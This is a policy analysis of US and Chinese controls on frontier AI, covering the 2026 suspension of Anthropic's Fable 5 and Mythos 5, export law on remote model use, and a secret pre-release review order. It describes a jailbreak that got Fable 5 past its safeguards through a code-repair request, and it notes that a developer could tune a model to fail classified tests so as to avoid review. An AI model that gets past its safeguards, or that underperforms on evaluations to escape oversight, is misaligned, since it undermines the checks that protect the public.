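Cheap energy, plentiful money and a central location drew AI companies to the Gulf, but the war of 2026 exposed the risk of building there. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region had outages. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, which cites a Reuters report that the UAE strike was the first known military disruption of a major US technology company's data centre. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported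 that on 30 April Amazon still expected repairs in the UAE to take several months and listed 37 services there as disrupted on its status page.

Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that if one fails, another can take over. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the UAE region lost two of its three zones at once in the strikes. Customers who had spread their work across zones in one country still lost service and needed a copy in another region.

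Iran's Fars News Agency said that the attack on the site in Bahrain was deliberate and aimed to show how the site supported the enemy's military. No independent source has confirmed this or established whether the strikes affected American military computing. But AWS runs Claude for some US intelligence work, so a commercial data centre can be a military target even if its other customers don't know it. Such sites are also easy to disable because their cooling units and generators stand in the open. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Kahn that he had spoken to many senior officials about such infrastructure and that almost none were thinking systematically about the risk.

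### Access in exchange for alignment

The Gulf's data centres are also part of a trade bargain. Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges and plans for Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. The UAE needed American chips for the campus and Washington's permission to import them. In return, according to the White House, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. It also agreed to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to prevent others from obtaining the technology.

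The chips then came through separate approvals. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Approving exports in batches preserves American leverage, since the UAE has to stay in good standing to receive the next batch. The American suppliers also remain subject to American law even when the machines are in the UAE.

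The American AI Exports Program, which Trump established by executive order in July 2025, offers other countries a similar arrangement. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and export finance. This is convenient for a country that has no AI industry and wants one supplier for everything, but it concentrates the country's dependence, because every layer then falls under one government's export rules.

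Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the June order damaged this sales effort by adding to other countries' frustration with American technology and their interest in sovereign AI. Export promotion depends on customers believing that supply will continue, and the order gave them a reason to doubt it. Chinese models offer an alternative. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and RUSI reports that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the Chinese government could also restrict later models. Countries would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those would gradually become outdated.

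### The Evian summit

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after the American order. On the last day, they discussed AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) reports that President Macron described the order as partly "strictly nationalist". But according to RUSI, the leaders and companies did not discuss the order in their meeting and reached no conclusion.

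The summit's documents treat energy and minerals much more concretely than AI. In its *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the G7 encourages oil importers to build reserves in line with the IEA's 90-day rule, calls for reform of the World Trade Organization, and asks all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". That last request appears in a passage about energy and other commodities, so it may not cover AI models. The leaders also promised to bring in energy by more routes that avoid Hormuz, according to Gulf Today's *G7 leaders back Ukraine, plan greater pressure on Russia* (2026). In a separate declaration on critical minerals, they aimed to reduce dependence on single suppliers and expressed concern about economic coercion, according to Asianet Newsable's *G7 leaders target critical minerals supply chain resilience, curb coercion* (2026).

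The growth statement calls on finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, and on the G7's cyber experts to share more information. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts 182 commitments in nine documents. Of these commitments, 35 concern critical minerals, more than any other subject. None of the documents is specifically about AI, although the one on children's online safety touches on chatbots. In June 2026 the G7 governments had collective plans for a shortage of oil or minerals but did not adopt one for the loss of a frontier model.

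### Three precedents

The United States has controlled access to important technologies before. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared free software, and companies lobbied against losing foreign sales. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls work badly on software that anyone can copy almost for free. This applies to open-weight models but much less to closed ones like Claude, because foreign users never receive a copy and the government can act on the servers.

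Satellite navigation is a closer match to AI because its owner can also withdraw it. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together, these three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances are never fully credible, even between allies.

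The comparison with satellite navigation has limits. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, and the delay was tolerable because a position fix from an older design is still useful. A rival AI model that took as long would be far out of date when it launched. GPS is also a one-way broadcast, so its owner doesn't learn what users do with it, while an AI company receives every request.

During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still exists. CoCom shows that governments can restrict a broad range of technology for decades when the main suppliers agree on whom to exclude. By contrast, Washington issued the order of June 2026 alone and at first excluded its allies along with everyone else, which gave the allies little reason to help enforce the policy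 and some reason to look for a way around it.

### The case against treating AI as a security matter

Some researchers think the language of security is part of the problem. RUSI uses the term "securitisation" for when officials describe an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. On this view, decisions about who may use a model, when and on what terms have moved out of ordinary politics and are now made by a few people in Washington and Silicon Valley.

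RUSI also argues that this narrows the security debate, with officials concentrating on the newest closed models and paying too little attention to the tools and skills of the people who use them, or to basic defences such as proper login controls. Woodward and Rogoyski partly agree, since they find that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions. A ministry that spends its budget on guaranteed access to a frontier model but leaves old software unpatched has probably made itself less safe.

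The secrecy may also hurt companies. RUSI warns that without shared standards for access, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, and one that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Other developers may welcome giving the government early access, because it can help them win contracts. In both cases, the government gains influence over a product that foreign customers also depend on.

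Treating AI as a strategic resource encourages every country to build its own models. RUSI sees national and regional models from Latin America to Southeast Asia as partly a response to restricted access, but doubts they can bring full independence. Woodward and Rogoyski take the security risk seriously but also fear a wasteful scramble.

These objections apply most strongly to how governments have made decisions. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, and the cut-off in June showed that the danger to dependent states was real. Whether the spending is wasteful also depends on what a country builds. Unlike an oil tank, a national data centre can do ordinary work between crises, and it can run many models. A national frontier model needs expensive retraining every year just to stay the same distance behind the leading models.

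## How a producing state cuts off foreign users

The US government shut foreign users out of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress wrote for machines, software and technical documents. The act lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and decides on licences.

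BIS keeps a public list of controlled items, which exporters normally check to see whether a product needs a licence. A licence can be required to export an item from the United States. Long after a chip or program has left the country, a licence can still be required to send it from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or to change who holds it or what it is used for within a foreign country (an "in-country transfer").

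BIS can also bypass the list by telling one company, in a confidential "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or use. The letter takes effect at once, without a published draft or comment period. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

Export law also applies inside the United States. If an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign engineer at its office in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign.

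### The abandoned rule for model weights

The US government had written an export rule for AI models once before. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion framework, which covered both chips and weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters would have needed permission to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted open-weight models.

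The framework sorted countries into three tiers. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan among the trusted partners in the top tier. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier. Most of the world was in the middle tier, with caps on the advanced chips it could import. An exception let companies from the United States and certain allied countries send closed model weights anywhere except to an embargoed country.

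The threshold would have become less effective as training became more efficient. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about a seventeenth of the computation set by the threshold, and the rule would not have covered a closed model trained as efficiently.

BIS never enforced the framework. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the framework and write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Even if BIS had enforced it, the framework would not have cut off ordinary customers abroad, because its control on models applied only to copies of the weights.

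### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order of June 2026 did reach those customers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies it as an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, even to its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, on a Friday evening. Anthropic couldn't determine users' nationality from their internet addresses, so it shut out Americans too.

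| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | The public | A small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | The letter arrives, and Anthropic shuts both models off | No customers | No customers |
| 23 June | Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sues the government | No customers | No customers |
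| 26 June | A second letter exempts certain organisations | No customers | The exempted US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | No customers | The exempted US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic switches Fable 5 back on | The public | US organisations, while talks continue about other partners |

Mythos, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, became available again first. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The public may have had to wait for Fable 5 partly because Anthropic could check a short list of organisations much more easily than the nationality of every user.

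### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, but disagree about how much harm it could do.

Rozenshtein takes the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 usable as a cyberweapon. He says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused.

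In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. The company said that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

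In one example in Amazon's report, Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model in later tests could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied attackers little that they couldn't already get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. That agreement is notable because CAISI belongs to the department that sent the letter, although strong safeguards could still have had one serious gap.

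The claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to assess. Neither of the company's two public statements mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model before the order. Afterwards, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. Press reports offer other explanations. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* mentions concern about access for SK Telecom, a South Korean partner. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* relays a report that officials feared a China-linked group might gain access to the models. Both accounts are second-hand, but they would fit the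 letter's legal grounds, which concern foreign military intelligence, better than the jailbreak does.

### Who lost what

Anthropic said it had deployed the withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. Many of them were only inconvenienced, because the company's older models still worked. The reviewer at ServeTheHome wrote in *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* of having to abandon a software project partway through because Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute, was much less accurate at it. Legion complained that its Canadian teams could no longer use a tool its business relied on.

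Foreign security defenders lost more, because few other models could do what Mythos 5 did. The European Union received an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees were also barred from the models. Rozenshtein points out that these employees could have included the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

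Some companies may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents may pass requests to a model in the background, and that some switch to the newest version automatically. An American company could have broken the rules if one of these tools had given a foreign contractor access to the model.

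Buying the models through another company's cloud did not avoid the licence requirement, which applied to the models themselves, whoever sold them. Keeping a copy on a server in Europe would not have avoided it either, because the letter also covered reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Customers using other clouds could also expect to wait longer for access to return. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible".

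Another order might cut off only foreign users. In June, American customers lost the models too, which gave the government a domestic reason to settle quickly. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If companies can separate users by nationality, a foreign cut-off will not affect American customers and could last longer.

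### Is remote use an export?

The order was lawful only if Anthropic "exports" a model when a foreigner uses it on an American server. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export attorney Loveless, sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian technology with military uses that they exist to govern. Other lawyers accept that some export controls could apply to a model but doubt that they extend to everyone who uses it.

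Weights are the simplest case because they are the technology itself, so sending them to another country is clearly an export. Rozenshtein concludes that a control on weights alone would affect only Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and not customers.

The government could argue instead that some of a model's answers are exports. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted two whole models without identifying any kind of answer, or any controlled item an answer would help someone build.

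The letter seems to have relied on the broadest theory, that access to the model is itself an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that foreigners could use software on a remote server without a licence if they received no source code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the agency's website. A 2016 BIS rule on deemed exports similarly says that a company releases technology when it reveals it to someone, not when it gives them potential access.

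According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department would likely argue that access to a model is as good as possession, because users can train a rival model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this.

Harvard Law Review replies that the possibility of distilling a model should not turn its use into an export, by analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is nearly unreadable. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but sharing object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is less convincing if distillation takes little effort, and it has probably already saved developers behind the frontier a good deal of computation.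 A court might then see distillation as closer to copying than to laborious reconstruction.

The letter's legal grounds are also uncertain. It cited a section of the EAR on military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign spies but knows of no precedent for extending such a control to every foreigner. The other ground, a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies, fits a worldwide order better but still leaves open whether remote use is an export.

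In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

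Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to ban some cloud services to Russia. But the act protects the flow of "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it gives the Treasury no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Legion asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on that question. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to negotiate. Even a strong legal case would be little help to a foreign government in an emergency. In this case, users lost the models within hours, and Legion sued eleven days later.

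### Speed, criteria and allies

The argument for a fast and secret order is that a dangerous model can do harm while officials are still drafting a rule. If attackers can use the model against a power grid today, a control imposed after months of public comment would come too late, and nobody can take back the answers the model has already given. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, provided that outside experts assess them and the law guards against favouritism.

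The June order had neither protection. There is no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may withdraw a model. Reddie observes that no developer can yet make a useful model impossible to jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak is enough, officials could withdraw almost any model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether an order like this is meant to protect security or to punish the developer.

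Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Evaluators would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would score very low for added ability on Anthropic's account, because weaker models could do the same, but high on Sacks's. The scale would clarify what each side has to prove in such a dispute, though it would not settle it.

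It is harder to warn customers and still act quickly, because attackers would get the same warning. The lack of criteria is less justifiable, since the government could publish them long before it needs to use them. Mayer Brown also points to category 0Y521 of the existing control list, where BIS can temporarily place a newly identified technology. Using it would give every developer the same technical definition, so that each would not have to wait for a private letter.

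The government could also have acted quickly without treating allies like adversaries. The diffusion framework had already sorted countries by trust, and the exemptions of 26 June showed that officials could approve users by name. They could have exempted allied governments' security agencies, which are at least as easy to identify as private American companies. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes reduces what everyone knows about a model's dangers.

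Some critics doubt that such controls do much good. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, argues that officials overstated the threat and that flaws in commercial software are a large part of the real problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. That is probably true over a few years, but a delay can still be valuable. Open-weight models are about half a year behind in cybersecurity, which gives defenders time to fix many flaws if they have access to the better model.

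### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

In November, BIS took a different approach to remote use. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries. BIS guidance of May 2026 had already confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply such chips to Chinese-owned companies, but data centres with other owners could still sell those companies computing time.

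A US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

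BIS sets the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites.

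The rule avoids the weakest point of the June letter. BIS attached the condition to the chip, whose shipment is clearly an export, so it did not have to claim that renting a chip is also an export. A later change of use can trigger the requirement again. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this narrows the agency's earlier position on cloud services without completely reversing it.

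Customers also got more warning than in June. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The threshold may still change, because the rule is interim and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule formally removes most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights.

Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule now also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can, which makes it harder for these countries to reduce their dependence on American companies.

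### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 40 technologies to a national catalogue, 23 of them in AI, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, says exporters could not transfer some of these at all, such as the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and would need a licence for others. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the government calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country.

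The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign company could keep sending requests to a model in China, but a Chinese developer might need a licence to install the same model in that company's own data centre. The American order in June did nearly the opposite, cutting off remote users.

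| Measure | What it controls | Who is affected | What it leaves alone | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion framework, January 2025 (never enforced) | Advanced chips and the weights of large closed models | Foreign buyers, by country tier | Open-weight models and remote use of closed ones | About four months |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted after 18 days) | Two named models, including remote use | All foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | Other models | 90 minutes |
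| US chip rule, November 2026 (in force) | Advanced chips in data centres that serve certain companies | Companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries, and those who rent to them | Rental below the threshold | None for new shipments, 90 days for existing services |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Transfer and overseas deployment of listed AI technologies | Foreign recipients | Remote use and technology that is already public | A month of consultation, but registration at once |

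Fallback plans depend most on how China treats open-weight models. Technology that developers have already published is exempt, and the commerce ministry promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. But this suggests that a new open-weight model containing restricted technology might need a licence before release, which would let Beijing legally hold back newer versions. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

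The consultation closed on 15 November. Since the day of the proposal, exporters have had to register certain transfers with the government, and they must keep doing so until the final rules take effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, completed their registrations within a week, according to 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a Chinese news report.

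## How the United States reviews new models and restricts them in an emergency

The export order of June 2026 withdrew two models that were already on sale. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a separate process for examining models before release. That process builds on early-access schemes that the developers had started themselves.

### Early access run by the developers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find complicated software flaws and work out how an attacker could exploit them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said in June that the model had found thousands of flaws. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but let selected organisations use it through Project Glasswing to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Daybreak.

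These schemes give defenders a head start of perhaps half a year, judging by how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity. In that time, defenders have to find flaws and write, test and install the repairs. Organisations outside a scheme benefit only partly. If a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, a Portuguese hospital gets the repair too, but nobody uses the model to check the hospital's own booking system.

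The developer decides who may join, and it can also release some features more widely than others. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Most customers lose much less this way than if they had to wait for the whole model. However, dangerous requests are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Programmers ask models to find and fix flaws every day, and according to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with such a request.

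### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order* reports that he abandoned that draft in May and that the final version cut the period to 30 days.

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to write a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose a threshold. A developer can then ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, decides after consulting the White House's cyber and science officials and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to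 30 days. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month.

The test covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered. Some descriptions of the order leave this out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's best, which is close to the usual definition of a frontier model. Under the order's test, a small model built only for hacking could be covered while a more capable general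 model was not.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Two other clauses limit the protection this gives developers. One preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still turn to export controls ten days later. The other rules out any new right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue simply because officials had ignored the order's statement on licensing. It would have to claim that the government had no legal power to act. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that this claim would succeed against a compulsory permit, because Congress has passed no law that provides for one.

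Under the order, officials must also help government bodies at every level and operators of essential services get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. These operators include small ones such as community banks and rural hospitals. The order has no similar provision for allied governments or foreign operators.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The order gave the Treasury until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, together with AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to take part. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, describes it as a hub for coordinating the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Treasury leads it in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director.

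Two banks might use AI to scan the same free software library and find the same flaw. Without coordination, the few volunteers who maintain the library would receive two reports of it, perhaps among hundreds of false alarms. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent overlapping scans, confirm that the flaw is real, tell the volunteers how urgent it is and help distribute the repair. AI has made finding flaws much easier, but someone still has to write each repair and persuade users to install it.

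A central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to an attacker. It may also interest the NSA, which uses such flaws to spy on foreign computers and also helps defend American ones. The order has no rule on how long members may keep a flaw secret or when they should tell foreign governments that use the same software.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the framework for such reviews existed. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to the announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8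 July that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. The review therefore delayed access for ordinary customers by at least twelve days. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list of partners. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, writes that the federal government vetted them. OpenAI's announcement says only that the government knew who they were. A foreign company could get early access by persuading OpenAI if officials only received the list, but it would also need the support of US officials if they could remove names. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), understood the first users to be a small set of US companies.

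On the same day, the Commerce Department let named US organisations use Mythos 5 again. For a short time, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were available only to organisations on lists that the government had approved or at least seen.

In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, officials abuse this influence before an election by secretly approving one political party as a trusted partner and not the other. There is no evidence that they have done anything like this. But Washington could also use the same discretion in foreign policy, for instance to reward one ally and put pressure on another during trade talks.

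### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The White House did invite AI companies to review it, according to *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

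After officials met large technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would exempt cheaper open models. The exemption would spare small developers some work, and it reflects the fact that nobody can recall weights once they are public. But low cost is a poor sign that a model is harmless, because developers who follow a leader can match its abilities with far less computation. A future open model could therefore cross the cyber threshold at low cost.

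The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, groups on the left and the right had called for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had mostly been unable to see it. A large company that has read the criteria can plan its tests and launch dates around them, while a small company that hasn't seen them has to guess whether its model is covered or ask the NSA.

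Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to dependent states, because an allied agency may have a developer's promise of early access without knowing whether the developer is allowed to keep it.

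Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to fail them and avoid review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler screen based on computing power or general capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Officials would have to update the screen often as training becomes more efficient.

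### Is this licensing?

Executive Order 14409 contains no ban or penalty, whereas a licensing system normally forbids people to do something without permission and penalises those who do it anyway. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes White House spokeswoman Liz Huston calling the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that several steps now add up to a licensing system. In its account, the administration sets a standard, influences who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model, and the export order against Anthropic is the implied penalty for resisting. The Foundation for American Innovation, which leans right, had argued since the signing that the order in practice created an involuntary preapproval system. The Brennan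 Center (2026), a legal institute, suggested on 16 June that the ban on Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

The best-documented case is GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed its launch plans and then waited for clearance, but it agreed to this, so the case doesn't prove what would have happened if it had refused. The dispute with Anthropic comes closer to showing that, if David Sacks is right that the company had first refused a request to fix or withdraw its model. But that request concerned a model already on sale, not a review before release.

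In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared a planned security review to the way the government approves new drugs, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The order that Trump signed was weaker. But in December *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew. VandeHei compared this to a "secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or give the officials' reasons, so outsiders can't check the claim. If the report is accurate, the legally voluntary review is close to compulsory in practice.

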